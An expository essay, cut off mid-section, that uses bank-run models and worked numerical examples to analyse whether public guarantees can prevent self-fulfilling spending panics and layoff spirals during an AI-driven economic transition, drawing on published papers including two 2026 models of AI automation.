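# Public guarantees and self-fulfilling panics in an AI economic transition

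## How a guarantee can stop a bank run without being paid

If enough households fear losing their work to artificial intelligence, they may all cut their spending at once, and the lost sales may cause the layoffs they feared. A government might be able to prevent this by promising support beforehand, as deposit insurance prevents many bank runs. Such a promise is an *advance guarantee*, a public promise made before a crisis to pay people a stated amount if a stated loss occurs.

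Economists have worked out the theory of such guarantees most fully for banks. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw on any day, and lends most of the money out for years. If many customers want their money on the same day, the bank has to sell its loans quickly at a low price, and it may fail even though the loans were good. Customers know this, so each has a reason to withdraw merely because others might. Such a run is a *self-fulfilling panic*, an outcome that happens only because people expect it and act on that expectation. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) built the standard model of it in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, and Diamond (2007) simplified the model to an example that a reader can check by hand in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*.

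### A bank with a hundred depositors

A hundred people each deposit 1 unit. The bank puts the money into an asset that pays 2 per unit if the bank holds it to the end, and gives back only the original 1 if the bank sells it halfway. Of the hundred, 25 will need their money at the halfway point and 75 can wait. Nobody knows at the start which kind of depositor they will be, and when they do find out, the bank cannot check. (If it could, it would pay early only those with a real need, and there would be no story to tell.)

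Without a bank, each person would get 1 if they needed their money early and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.75. The bank offers 1.28 early or about 1.81 late, an average of 1.68. Cautious people still prefer the bank because it pays more if they need their money early, so a deposit is in effect insurance against that risk.

If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank owes them 25 × 1.28 = 32 and sells 32 units of the asset to pay them. The other 68 units grow to 136, which gives the 75 who waited about 1.81 each. That is more than 1.28, so a patient depositor who expects this outcome waits.

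The payoff from waiting falls as the expected number of early withdrawals goes up, because each early payment of 1.28 uses up more than the 1 unit that the depositor put in. If a fraction *f* of depositors withdraw early, each person who waits receives 2 × (1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*).

| Early withdrawals expected, out of 100 | Payment to each person who waits | Better choice for someone able to wait |
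|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 | wait |
| 50 | 1.44 | wait |
| 56.25 | 1.28 | no difference |
| 60 | 1.16 | withdraw |
| 70 | 0.69 | withdraw |
| 79 or more | 0 | withdraw |

The tipping point is 56.25 percent, and anyone who expects more withdrawals than that should withdraw too. The bank runs out of money at 79 withdrawals, because 79 × 1.28 is a little over 101 and the whole portfolio sells for 100.

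Two outcomes are therefore self-fulfilling, and both are stable. If depositors who had expected 25 withdrawals start to expect 27, waiting still pays about 1.79, so nobody changes plans and the scare dies out. If they expect 97, all the patient depositors withdraw too, bringing the total to 100. A depositor who waits while the other 99 run gets nothing. Economists call this a *coordination failure*, a situation with two or more stable outcomes in which people are stuck in the worse one because nobody gains by being the only one to change course. In the run, the bank pays 78 people in full and has almost nothing left for the other 22, although all 100 could have had at least 1 by never depositing.

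Because the good outcome is stable, only a large shift in depositors' beliefs can end it. That shift usually requires an event that everyone sees and knows others have seen. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that the bank is in trouble. The story can start a run even if many readers know it is wrong, because they expect other readers to act on it.

A bank's one defence of its own is to announce that it will close the counter after the 25th withdrawal. Then 68 units stay invested no matter how many people queue, so a patient depositor can count on 1.81 and has no reason to queue. The bank never has to carry out the threat. This defence works less well when the number of people with a real need varies from year to year, because in a year when 35 need their money, ten of them find the counter closed. Diamond and Dybvig prove that no contract a bank can write by itself gives the best result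 in that case.

A government guarantee can do better. The government promises that every depositor will receive 1.28 early or 1.81 late, however many withdraw. If all hundred withdraw, the bank owes 128 but has only 100. In Diamond and Dybvig's scheme, the government can cover the gap because, unlike a bank, it can tax people after they have taken their money out. A full run would leave each runner with 1 after tax, while anyone who had waited would get 2. Waiting therefore pays more even for a depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw, which makes it a *dominant strategy*, the best choice for a person or firm whatever the others do.

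So the 75 wait, the 25 withdraw, the bank pays everyone from its own assets, and the government never collects the tax. Diamond and Dybvig point out that this holds even if the tax would do great damage, as long as the government could levy it and depositors believe that it would. The result assumes that the number of genuine early withdrawals is known and that the asset is certain to pay 2. If the number varies, the government will sometimes have to levy the tax, and a bad enough tax could make people worse off than they would be without insurance. Dropping the assumption about the asset matters more.

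### Three problems that look alike

Bank runs look the same from the outside, whatever their cause. But small changes to Diamond's numbers turn the coordination failure into problems that a guarantee cannot solve, or can solve only by paying out.

Suppose the bank promises 1.70 for early withdrawal instead of 1.28. With only 25 early withdrawals it must sell 42.5 units, and the remaining 57.5 grow to 115, or 1.53 for each of the 75 who wait. Withdrawing is now a dominant strategy, because a patient depositor does better by withdrawing even if all the other patient depositors wait. Any early payment above 1.60 has this effect. All the patient depositors withdraw, the bank sells everything, and depositors get 1 on average. Everyone is worse off than if the patient depositors had waited, which would have given them 1.53 and the others 1.70. Reassurance is useless here because depositors are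 already right about what the others will do. A guarantee of 1.53 for those who wait only offers them what they were already refusing. The government would have to change the payoffs, for instance with a charge on early withdrawals. It could also top up the payment for waiting to 1.70, but that would cost it 12.5 units every time, whether or not there was a panic.

If the early payment is 1.28 again but the asset is bad and pays only 0.80 per unit at the end, then after 25 early withdrawals the 68 remaining units shrink to 54.4, or about 0.73 for each person who waits. This is a *fundamental loss*, one that occurs whatever people expect. Losing a job that AI would do more cheaply in any case is another example. Depositors are right to withdraw from this bank. If the government has guaranteed them 1.81 each, they will stay, and at the end it will owe them 136 against assets of 54.4, leaving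 taxpayers to cover the other 81.6. That may well be worth doing, since the depositors did not cause the loss and spreading it may be fairer than leaving it on 75 people, but it is a transfer and the government should budget for it as one. Preventing the run also adds to the loss, because the bank could have sold the 68 units for 68 at the halfway point and lost another 13.6 by holding them.

The cost of a guarantee depends on the problem it addresses, even if the promise to depositors is worded identically. It costs nothing if the problem is a coordination failure, and the full shortfall if the problem is a fundamental loss. If the problem is a harmful dominant strategy, the guarantee fails unless it becomes a standing subsidy.

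### Panics follow bad news

In the Diamond-Dybvig model, a run can start for any reason or none, even sunspots, if depositors believe in them. But *Banking Panics and Business Cycles* (Gorton 1988) tested rival explanations for American panics from 1865 to 1914 and concluded that they were "not random events". It found that a panic came whenever a leading indicator of recession reached a certain level.

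Calomiris and Gorton (1991), in *The Origins of Banking Panics*, studied the same period in more detail. They found that withdrawals were not unusually heavy in the weeks before panics, as they should have been if panics came from unlucky surges in withdrawals, say at harvest time when farmers needed cash. They count 18 occasions on which New York's banks were clearly under more seasonal strain than before one of the panics, and no panic came. Bad economic news predicts panics much better. Calomiris and Gorton looked for times when share prices, adjusted for wholesale prices, had fallen by more than about 7.4 percent in three months and the debts of failing businesses were more than 50 percent higher than a year earlier. From 1875, when the figures on failures begin, the only episodes that meet both conditions are the panics of 1884, 1890, 1893 and 1907 and a near-panic in 1896.

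The pattern is hard to explain if runs start without a prior trigger, but Calomiris and Gorton overstate it when they write that one can in this way "predict panics perfectly". There were only a few panics, and they chose the cut-offs knowing when those had occurred.

Real losses alone may not explain these panics, because the losses were small. In the worst panic depositors lost 2.1 cents per dollar, and in none did more than 1.28 percent of banks fail. (Losses were far heavier in the 1930s, which Gorton found broke the earlier pattern.) On Calomiris and Gorton's reading, people knew that some banks were in trouble but could not tell which, so they took their money out of all of them. The bad news was real, but withdrawals from sound banks went far beyond what it justified. The deposit contract alone did not make panics inevitable either, since Canadian banks offered the same kind of deposit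 and had no panics after the 1830s. Calomiris and Gorton credit Canada's large banks, which had branches across the country and came to one another's aid.

*Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (Goldstein and Pauzner, 2005) combined the two views. In this version, the asset may fail, with a probability that depends on the state of the economy, and each depositor has slightly inaccurate private information about that state. Whatever others do, withdrawing is best if the state is bad enough, and waiting is best if it is good enough. In the wide range between these extremes, each patient depositor wants to do what the others are doing, a situation in which the original model could not be used to predict the outcome.

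Depositors' private readings of the economy determine whether they run. A depositor whose reading is just above the range where everyone is sure to run is better off running too, because the readings are only roughly accurate and many other depositors probably have readings inside that range. Someone with a slightly higher reading can work this out and will also run, and so on upwards. The same reasoning applies downwards from the range where everyone is sure to wait. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold. If the economy is worse than that, depositors run, and if it is better, only those who need the money withdraw.

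Goldstein and Pauzner stress that most runs below the threshold are still panics, because depositors would have stayed if they had expected others to stay. Bad news triggers these runs but isn't bad enough to justify them on its own. The more the bank promises to pay for early withdrawal, the higher the threshold, so milder bad news can set off a run.

A guarantee can still remove the panics in the middle range, which are more common when the economy is weak. But the banks it rescues then hold assets that really are in some danger. If a bank's asset has a nine-in-ten chance of paying off, a run on the bank is wasteful and a guarantee that stops it is good policy, even though the government will have to pay out one time in ten.

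### When the promise falls due

If a guarantee may have to be paid, it matters how people behave under it. *Moral hazard* is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when someone else bears the loss. Goldstein and Pauzner's example is the payment a bank promises to depositors who withdraw early. Raising this payment makes a run more likely, which gives an uninsured bank a reason to limit it. An insured bank does not bear the full cost of a run, so it promises too much. Depositors may also grow careless. In testimony to a United States Senate committee, *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform to Stabilize Our Banking System*, DiVito (2023) describes the theory that uninsured depositors watch their bank and so keep its managers cautious, but reports that many experts doubt whether they do this at all.

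*Government Guarantees and Financial Stability* (Allen, Carletti and colleagues, 2018) adds guarantees to a bank-run model in the tradition of Goldstein and Pauzner. It finds that guarantees leave people better off because banks can then offer depositors more protection against having to withdraw early, even though this sometimes makes runs more likely. An earlier version of the paper separates two effects. A guarantee makes a run less likely for a given amount of risk, but banks respond by taking more risk, which is the moral hazard problem. A rise in bank failures after a government introduces a guarantee would therefore not by itself show that the guarantee was a mistake.

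*Credibility* is the degree to which people believe that a promise will be kept when keeping it is costly. In the early 1930s the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, already had the power to lend to troubled banks but made little use of it. Diamond and Dybvig argue that a run can start merely because depositors doubt the central bank's willingness to lend. They prefer deposit insurance because it binds the government by law, a point Diamond also makes. A central bank that must always rescue banks encourages them all to take the same risks, since it will have to save them together, but one that may refuse leaves depositors unsure whether it will help. Diamond and Dybvig's solution is to insure depositors but still punish a bank's owners and managers when it fails.

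Depositors also need reason to believe that the government could pay. *Fiscal capacity* is the amount a government could raise by tax, borrowing or money creation when a guarantee falls due. In the hundred-depositor bank, the most the government could owe halfway through is 28, the gap between the 128 promised and the 100 available. If it could raise only 10, the money would run out after the 85th depositor. Everyone would then want to be among the first 85, and the run would return despite the guarantee.

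The theory relies on the power to tax, but few real schemes do. Turdaliev and Zhang report in *Bank Runs and Privately Funded Solutions* that in 2013 the banks themselves paid for about 77 percent of the world's deposit insurance schemes. Most schemes build up a fund from premiums in advance, and in many rich countries the fund has no government backstop. Such a fund can handle the failure of a few banks, but only a state can keep the promise in a run on most of them at once. If the promise is in money rather than goods, a state with its own currency can also create the money, and everyone who holds the currency then pays through higher prices.

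## When fear of losing work can create the slump it expects

A household that fears unemployment can protect itself much as a nervous depositor does. It puts off buying a car, stops eating out and builds up savings in case its wages stop. Economists call this *precautionary saving*, which means saving more because future income has become riskier. But one household's spending pays another's wages. If many households cut back in the same few months, firms sell less, hire fewer people and lay off workers. Those still employed then have more reason to fear unemployment, so they cut back further. This loop is called a *demand spiral*.

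After the 2007–2009 recession, Federal Reserve officials worried that fear of losing work could make the downturn worse. *The unemployment-risk channel in business cycle fluctuations* (Broer, Druedahl and colleagues, 2022) quotes the minutes of a meeting in which they wrote that "fear of unemployment could well lead to further increases in the saving rate". It is harder to say whether such fear could also start a downturn in an otherwise healthy economy. The cost of a public guarantee depends on the answer, just as the cost of guaranteeing bank deposits depends on whether fear alone could cause a run.

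### A hundred households

In this example with made-up numbers, a hundred households earn 100 each. Any household can hoard, or cut its spending to build a buffer, but going without things leaves it worse off by the equivalent of 5. If few households hoard, everyone stays in work. If most hoard, sales fall so far that 20 households lose their jobs. A jobless household ends up 60 worse off without a buffer (odd jobs and relatives make up the rest of its lost income) and 20 worse off with one.

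When nobody else hoards, a household is in no danger of losing its job, so it spends as usual rather than pay 5 for protection it doesn't need. When most others hoard, it has a one-in-five chance of losing its job. Spending as usual then costs it 0.2 × 60 = 12 on average, while hoarding costs 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9. So it hoards, and the others do too for the same reason. Both outcomes are stable. In the slump the hundred households lose 900 in total, even though workers' skills and the machines are as good as before.

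A household hoards once it thinks a slump is more than 62.5 percent likely, because the buffer costs 5 and is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 in a slump.

Now the government promises to pay *g* to every household that loses its job, capped so that no household ends up better off than before. The first 20 does nothing to stop the hoarding, because it helps a jobless household with a buffer exactly as much as one without. Above 20, a household with a buffer has recovered its whole loss, so more money helps only a household without one. The gain from hoarding therefore falls to 0.2 × (60 − *g*), which is below the cost of 5 once *g* is more than 35.

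| Guarantee | Average cost of spending as usual in a slump | Average cost of hoarding in a slump | Better choice | Treasury's bill if 20 lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 9 | hoard | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | 5 | hoard | 400 |
| 30 | 6 | 5 | hoard | 600 |
| 35 | 5 | 5 | no difference | 700 |
| 40 | 4 | 5 | spend as usual | 800 |
| 60 | 0 | 5 | spend as usual | 1,200 |

With a guarantee of 40, spending as usual is a dominant strategy, so nobody hoards, nobody loses a job, and the treasury never pays the 800. A guarantee of 30 is too small to rule out a slump, but it makes one harder to start, because households now hoard only if they think a slump is more than 83 percent likely.

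This assumes that people believe the promise. If they think it will be kept only with probability *q*, the gain from hoarding in a slump is 0.2 × (40 − *q* × (*g* − 20)). A guarantee of 40 then works only if *q* is above 0.75, while a guarantee of 60 works if *q* is above 0.375. A government that people only half trust could therefore compensate by promising more, but only up to a point. A household that loses nothing when it loses its job has little reason to keep it, which is the moral hazard problem again, and the treasury must be able to pay 1,200 in a slump instead of 800.

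The treasury may not be able to pay what the government promised. If it can raise at most 500 in a slump, the 20 jobless households will get 25 each, whatever the promise. Anyone who works this out will hoard, because hoarding still saves 0.2 × 35 = 7 at a cost of 5. To prevent the slump, the treasury must be able to raise more than 700 during one, even though the slump then never happens.

Vague promises may fail too. *Job insecurity and equilibrium determinacy in a rational expectations, New Keynesian model* (Vota and Errichiello, 2025) models an economy in which the government and the central bank know more than households do. The model has one stable outcome if the authorities share everything they know without ambiguity, but it may have several or none if they are ambiguous. However, accurate news can make workers feel less secure. The model deals with information about the economy,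 not promises of money, so it is an inference that a guarantee with unclear terms would leave the same room for panic.

If AI removes 20 jobs regardless of how much people spend, a household is better off hoarding even when it expects everyone else to spend as usual. Confidence in other people's spending is then no longer enough to keep households spending. A guarantee of 40 still steadies spending, because it cuts the gain from hoarding to 4. But the treasury must now pay 800, which is 8 percent of what the hundred households used to earn and 10 percent of what the 80 still in work earn.

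In this example, real job losses make a panic more expensive to prevent. If hoarding would destroy 20 jobs in addition to those AI took, the chance of losing a job in the slump is 40 percent. The guarantee then also has to be bigger, because people gain from hoarding unless *g* is above 47.5. The treasury would pay about 950 for the jobs AI took, but it would have to be able to pay 1,900 for people to believe the guarantee.

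### When an economy can have two outcomes

The example has two outcomes because every household switches from spending to hoarding at the same point. Real households differ, and some will barely react. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, worked out how strongly people must react to one another for an economy to get stuck. They noticed that several seemingly unrelated theories of unemployment shared the same structure, which they reduced to a simple game.

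Each player in the game chooses how much to do, such as how much to produce. If one player's doing more benefits the others, players will generally do too little, since none of them counts that benefit. If it also makes the others want to do more, the game has a multiplier, meaning a small shock grows as it passes from player to player. Neither property is enough to produce two stable outcomes. Those require some range in which each player responds at least one-for-one to a change by everyone else, and even that does not guarantee them.

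Cooper and John illustrate this with two industries whose people buy each other's products. People in each industry spend half their income on the other's goods and half on something neither industry produces. Suppose outside customers cut their purchases from each industry by 10. Each loses 10 in sales, then another 5 because people in the other industry have less to spend, then 2.5, and so on to a total of 20. The slump is twice as big as the shock, but it ends when the outside customers come back. If people instead spend everything on the other industry's goods, each industry's output can move one-for-one with the other's, and the economy can then settle at any of a range of output levels.

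When output is low, every firm would gain if all of them expanded together, but no firm gains by expanding alone, because its workers would spend most of their new wages elsewhere. Layoffs work the same way in reverse. When a firm lays off workers, they spend less, and other firms bear most of the lost sales. Those firms' losses are a *demand externality*. Cooper and John point out that this problem cannot arise if firms can sell as much as they like at the going price. It requires imperfect competition or prices that are slow to adjust.

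Lost wages alone are unlikely to produce a one-for-one response, since people usually cut their spending by less than the income they lose. Fear could make up the difference, because people who have lost nothing cut back too. This is an inference from Cooper and John's condition, but a model by Jonathan Heathcote and Fabrizio Perri, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, works in much the same way. Davies (2015) describes the model in *Crisis of confidence*, an article in the bank's magazine.

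In the model, from Heathcote and Perri's *Wealth and Volatility*, the deciding factor is household wealth, mostly housing. When house prices are high, a family can live off its wealth if one member loses a job, so bad news about jobs makes it save only a little more. When house prices are low, saving rises steeply with expected unemployment. If everyone then expects high unemployment, they all cut spending, firms hire less, and unemployment rises as expected. In the example of the hundred households, wealthy families already have a buffer and gain nothing by hoarding.

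American households had lost a great deal of wealth before the recession. From 2007, the median net worth of households headed by people of prime working age fell by 50 percent. In the model's simulations, similar to what happened, house prices fall well before unemployment rises and are still low five years after the recession ends. Heathcote and Perri assume that house prices first fell because people came to want housing less, and they do not explain why.

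To check the mechanism, they used two kinds of American data on household income, wealth and spending. As the recession began, both rich and poor households cut their spending relative to income, and the poor cut theirs by about 4 percent more, as the model predicts. Because spending is compared with income, the gap isn't simply the result of poorer people losing more pay. But poorer households may also have found it harder to borrow, which would have the same effect. Even if fear explains the whole gap, it shows only that people with little wealth react more strongly to risk, which could also be true in an economy with a single outcome.

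The model implies that unemployment benefits are a better remedy than government purchases. Taxing workers to pay for purchases makes them poorer, so they save more, which cancels the effect of the purchases. Taxing them to pay for generous unemployment benefits also makes them poorer, but the benefits remove their reason for saving.

### When fear only makes a bad shock worse

Other economists have given fear a smaller role. In Den Haan, Rendahl and Riegler's *Unemployment (Fears) and Deflationary Spirals* (2015), every recession starts with a real fall in productivity, and fear makes it deeper. This happens only when people cannot fully insure themselves against unemployment and wages, set in money terms, are slow to change. Either condition alone makes recessions milder.

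Fear of losing work can raise unemployment when wages are slow to change and people lack insurance against losing their jobs. Frightened people want to hold more money, and prices fall. Wages don't fall with them, so workers become more expensive and profits shrink. Shares then look like a poor investment, fewer new firms start, and unemployment and the fear of it both rise. Neither condition has this effect alone. If wages are slow to change but everyone has full insurance, a fall in activity pushes prices up, which makes workers cheaper in real terms and encourages firms to hire. If people lack insurance but wages adjust freely, frightened people save more, and some of the extra saving goes into company shares and pays for new jobs.

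Everyone in this model, including people in work, wants substantial unemployment insurance, partly because it weakens the spiral and so protects the value of their investments. When Den Haan and colleagues remove the economy-wide shocks and leave only individual bad luck, people want much less.

Ravn and Sterk (2017), in *Job uncertainty and deep recessions*, describe a similar loop that runs through hiring. When jobs become easier to lose and harder to find, people save more and buy less. Firms that are slow to change their prices then advertise fewer vacancies, which makes jobs even harder to find. In the 2013 version of the paper, Sterk and Ravn report that the effect is small if people can insure themselves fully, if prices adjust freely or if most unemployment is short. The length of unemployment matters for AI because a worker whose occupation is disappearing needs much more savings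 than one who expects to find a similar job in a month.

In models like these, a guarantee would make the slump smaller but could not prevent it, and the government would have to pay the people who lost their jobs to the original shock. The two kinds of model overlap, however. Ravn and Sterk (2016), in *Macroeconomic Fluctuations with HANK & SAM*, find that an "unemployment trap" can exist as well as the normal state of the economy. If the risk of unemployment rises strongly enough in bad times, demand can fall so low that hiring is no longer profitable. Hiring then falls to a minimum, which keeps the risk high and demand low. In the trap, the central bank's usual rule for setting interest rates controls inflation but not unemployment.

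Expectations can also destabilize the economy near its normal state. In Ravn and Sterk's model, a central bank may not be able to prevent this by raising interest rates more than one-for-one with inflation, though economists usually hold that it can.

Falling wages could prevent such a slump, because wages tend to fall in recessions and a worker with lower wages has less to lose. Ravn and Sterk argue that the fear of losing work has the stronger effect. Their evidence is that American interest rates, adjusted for inflation, have been low when jobs were scarce, as they would be if people were then saving more. This evidence is weak because their measure is based on the rate that the Federal Reserve controls, which it cuts in recessions anyway.

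### How large the effect is

Estimates of how much fear adds to unemployment differ by a factor of ten or more. Broer and colleagues compared a model of the American economy with a version in which households are insured against their own unemployment, and concluded that fear accounts for about a third of the observed swings in unemployment. Unemployment therefore moves about half as much again as it otherwise would. The result depends partly on timing, because layoffs rise early in a downturn and hiring reaches its low point six to sixteen months later, which gives workers a long time to worry. Without this timing, the effect is half the size. The published version of the paper (2025) reports the same two-to-one ratio for output.

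Consolo and Hänsel (2026) find a much smaller effect in *HANK faces Unemployment*. They compared a detailed model with a copy in which households believe that their risk of unemployment never changes. Fear raised the total response of unemployment by between 1.3 and 4.8 percent, depending on which of five shocks hit the economy, so a rise of one percentage point without fear would become at most 1.05 points. Other changes in saving during a recession offset some of the saving by frightened workers. For example, people who depend on income from profits and investments run down their savings when that income falls. When safe assets are plentiful, extra saving also has little effect on inflation and may even steady investment.

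The two teams measured different things, which explains part of the gap. Giving households real insurance, as Broer and colleagues did, changes their fears and also protects the income of those who lose their jobs. Even so, Consolo and Hänsel's model is richer, and its result is a reason to doubt that fear causes a third of ordinary swings in unemployment.

Neither figure measures the size of a self-fulfilling panic, because the model was solved with an approximation that cannot show an economy jumping from one outcome to another. The approximation holds near the economy's normal state. Consolo and Hänsel expect it to work for moderate shocks but say that fear may matter more in large ones.

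How quickly people revise their beliefs also matters, because a panic requires them to fear job losses before the actual risk rises. *Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles* (2025), a Bank of Canada working paper, used survey answers and statistical estimates to trace Americans' expectations of losing and finding jobs back to 1978. Those expectations were mostly slow to adjust when the real risks changed. Workers therefore saved too little as recessions began, which weakened the demand spiral at first but left them exposed and slowed the recovery. The data include no episode in which people expected a new technology to take a large share of jobs at once, so they may be a poor guide to how people would react to that prospect.

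### Why the data rarely decide

At least three models can reproduce the Great Recession in the United States. In Heathcote and Perri's model, pessimism becomes self-fulfilling once house prices have fallen. In Sterk and Ravn's 2013 model, fear of losing work amplifies the effects of a moderate mismatch between workers and vacancies. The model in *Coordinating business cycles* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2025) does not rely on household fear.

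In Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's model, a firm can pay a fixed cost to use a more productive technology. This is worth doing only if the firm has enough customers, which requires other firms to be producing a lot. Firms have slightly different private information, as in Goldstein and Pauzner's model of bank runs, so a change of mood alone can never cause a slump. The effects of a small shock fade, but after a large one firms stop using the better technology and invest less, and having less capital makes it even harder for them to return to high output. When Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel fed the 2007 to 2009 fall in productivity into the model and then let productivity recover, output stayed at a lower level.

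A slump like that needs a real shock to start it, but a coordination failure keeps it going after the shock has gone. Government purchases do harm in most states of this economy, but they help when it is about to tip into a slump, and each unit spent can then raise output by up to three units. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel still prefer subsidizing firms to government purchases, and they do not study guarantees to households.

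Savings data do not settle the matter either. Consolo and Hänsel accept that households save more when their own risk of unemployment rises, but note that the effect on the whole economy is very hard to test directly. In some models, fear is crucial even though nobody ever saves more. If everyone tries to save more and there are no extra assets to hold, incomes fall until people stop trying. The data would then show lower incomes and unchanged total savings.

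A cleaner test needs something that frightens people without otherwise affecting the economy. In *Sentimental Business Cycles*, Lagerborg, Pappa and Ravn used deaths in mass shootings in the United States, and found that they caused a persistent fall in consumer confidence, which reduced industrial production. This is good evidence that a loss of confidence can reduce economic activity by itself. It does not show that the economy has two stable outcomes, because a multiplier would produce the same fall in an economy with only one. The fear that follows a shooting may also work differently from the fear of losing a job.

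Evidence from forecasts is similarly limited. Brianti and Cormun (2024) identified swings in analysts' forecasts that were unrelated to a broad range of measured economic conditions and were followed by booms and busts. They propose that such expectations are self-fulfilling, but say the nature of the disturbances is hard to determine. Forecasters may have had information that the measured conditions did not capture.

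Chahrour and Jurado (2018), in *News or Noise?*, proved that two explanations of changing beliefs, which economists had treated as rivals, are observationally equivalent. In one, people receive early news of real changes to come, and in the other they react to signals that contain errors. Any pattern in the data that fits one explanation also fits the other.

The same difficulty arises when workers cut their spending because they expect AI to take their jobs. Spending falls before the layoffs whether the workers foresaw them or helped cause them, so the order of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

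## Two models of AI layoffs and what a guarantee does in each

A worker who loses a job to AI buys less because the pay has stopped, even if nobody else is frightened. Two papers from 2026 model this drop in spending but leave out precautionary saving by people who still have jobs. In both, firms can automate so much that they reduce their own profits. In the first paper, firms do so whatever they expect other firms to do, while in the second they may do so only because they expect others to. A government promise to support laid-off workers therefore has different effects in the two models.

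### Automating whatever the others do

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University, models an industry of identical firms. Each decides what share of its tasks to hand to AI. In the version of June 2026, the result depends on four quantities:

- *s* is the saving per automated task, meaning the wage *w* minus what the AI costs.
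- *ℓ* is the sales the industry loses per automated task. A displaced worker recovers a fraction *η* (eta) of the lost pay from a new job, benefits or elsewhere, and workers spend a fraction *λ* (lambda) of their income on the industry's products. So *ℓ* = *λ* × (1 − *η*) × *w*.
- *N* is the number of firms.
- *k* is friction. Fitting AI to the next task costs *k* times the share of tasks the firm has already automated, so each task is harder than the last.

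A firm that automates one more task keeps the whole saving *s*. The industry loses *ℓ* in sales, but the firms share that loss, so the firm loses only *ℓ*/*N*. It automates until the next task would cost as much to integrate as it would gain, when the automated share of tasks reaches (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*. Firms that decided together would count the whole loss and stop at (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*. The gap between the two shares is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) / *k*, which is zero for a monopolist, because it bears the whole loss, and grows with the number of competitors.

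In one of Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrations, AI costs 30 percent as much as the worker it replaces, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay, and workers spend half their income in the industry. With a wage of 100 per task, *s* is 70 and *ℓ* is 35. If *k* is 100, the results per 100 of wages the industry used to pay are as follows.

| Who decides | Tasks automated | Saved on wages, after AI fees | Integration cost | Lost sales | Change in profit | Workers' income |
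|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms together | 35% | 24.5 | 6.1 | 12.3 | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| Seven firms separately | 65% | 45.5 | 21.1 | 22.8 | +1.6 | 54.5 |
| Very many firms separately | 70% | 49 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 0 | 51 |

When there are very many firms, they automate at twice the cooperative rate. Their profit is then the same as before AI, and their workers lose almost half their income.

The rate at which a firm automates does not depend on what its rivals do. If they hold back, it sells more, but it saves just as much by automating its next task. Automation is a dominant strategy, as withdrawing was for depositors in the bank that promised too much for early withdrawal. The firms automate even though they can all foresee the damage. Falk and Tsoukalas make the same distinction, noting that in a pure coordination failure firms need only agree on the better outcome. Here any firm that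 signed an agreement would gain by breaking it.

A basic income, paid to everyone regardless of whether they work, raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates. It therefore improves workers' lives and raises firms' profits without changing the automation rate firms choose. It may even widen the gap a little, because higher profits attract new firms, and each then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. In Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, a basic-income advocate calls the paper's core idea good but says it goes wrong on basic income. Falk and Tsoukalas say their result should not be read as a verdict on every design.

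A guarantee paid only to people who lose their jobs works differently, because it raises *η*. If it raised the recovered share of pay from 30 to 65 percent, *ℓ* would fall to 17.5. With very many firms, the gap would halve from 35 percentage points to 17.5, but firms would still automate 70 percent of tasks. The gap would narrow only because the cooperative rate would rise to 52.5 percent, since each layoff would do less harm to other firms' sales. With seven firms, automation would rise from 65 to 67.5 percent.

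In this model the guarantee makes layoffs less damaging but doesn't prevent any, so the government pays out on every one. In the example, that costs 24.5 for every 100 of former wages. Replacing the lost pay completely would close the gap but cost 49, twice what the firms save after paying for integration. A proportional tax on profits could raise part of the money without changing how much firms automate, because it takes the same share whatever they choose. Falk and Tsoukalas also warn of moral hazard, since workers with generous benefits may be slower to retrain.

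Their own remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that other firms lose because of it, which is 35 in the example with very many firms. The tax would bring automation down to 35 percent, and the revenue could pay for retraining, which also raises *η*. A government would have to count automated tasks to collect the tax. A university press release, TMCnet's *New BU Research Reveals an "AI Layoff Trap" That Harms Both Workers* (2026), acknowledges that a country acting alone could push automation abroad.

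The model's most important assumption is that displaced workers end up earning less. If they moved into better-paid jobs, *η* would be above 1, each layoff would add to other firms' sales, and firms would automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting pay losses, and because AI may learn newly created jobs faster than people can move into them. They also say layoffs have not yet been large enough for anyone to detect the effect.

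The case for the tax disappears if AI becomes so cheap and easy to install that even firms acting together would automate everything. In the example, that happens when *k* falls from 100 to 35. According to Suan Dusit University's *Paper Review* (2026), Falk and Tsoukalas would then rely on a basic income funded from profits, which restores consumer spending.

### Keeping a team only if others do

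In Falk and Tsoukalas's main model, AI saves a firm the same amount per task whether its sales are high or low. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) drops that assumption. Its firms sell services in one region, and each can use a human team, whose cost is fixed, or AI, whose cost rises and falls with use. A team that also uses AI earns a higher margin on each sale than AI alone, so it is worth keeping only if sales are large enough for the extra margin to cover the extra payroll. Layoffs at other firms reduce sales, which can make a team that was worth keeping unprofitable.

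The title reverses the "big push", an old idea from development economics that factories are profitable only if many open together, because each factory's workers are customers of the others.

This example uses made-up numbers and the simplest version of the model, where wages are fixed and the owners live outside the region. Each firm's full team costs 100, and AI could replace workers who account for 60 of that. After paying for AI, a firm with a full team keeps 90 cents of every dollar of sales, and an automated firm keeps 70 cents. Customers outside the region spend 270 with each firm, and local workers spend half their wages locally.

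| What all the other firms do | Sales per firm | Profit with a full team | Profit if automated | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | 320 | 188 | 184 | keep the team |
| Automate | 290 | 161 | 163 | automate |

Both outcomes are stable. Every firm earns 188 if all keep their teams and 163 if all automate, but in the automated region a firm that rebuilt its team alone would lose 2. This is a coordination failure with a tipping point, because having a team pays only if more than a third of firms have one.

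The result depends on how much of the team AI can replace. A full team earns an extra 20 cents per dollar of sales, which comes to 64 when everyone else has a team and about 58 when nobody else does. Both outcomes can exist only if the payroll saving lies between those two figures.

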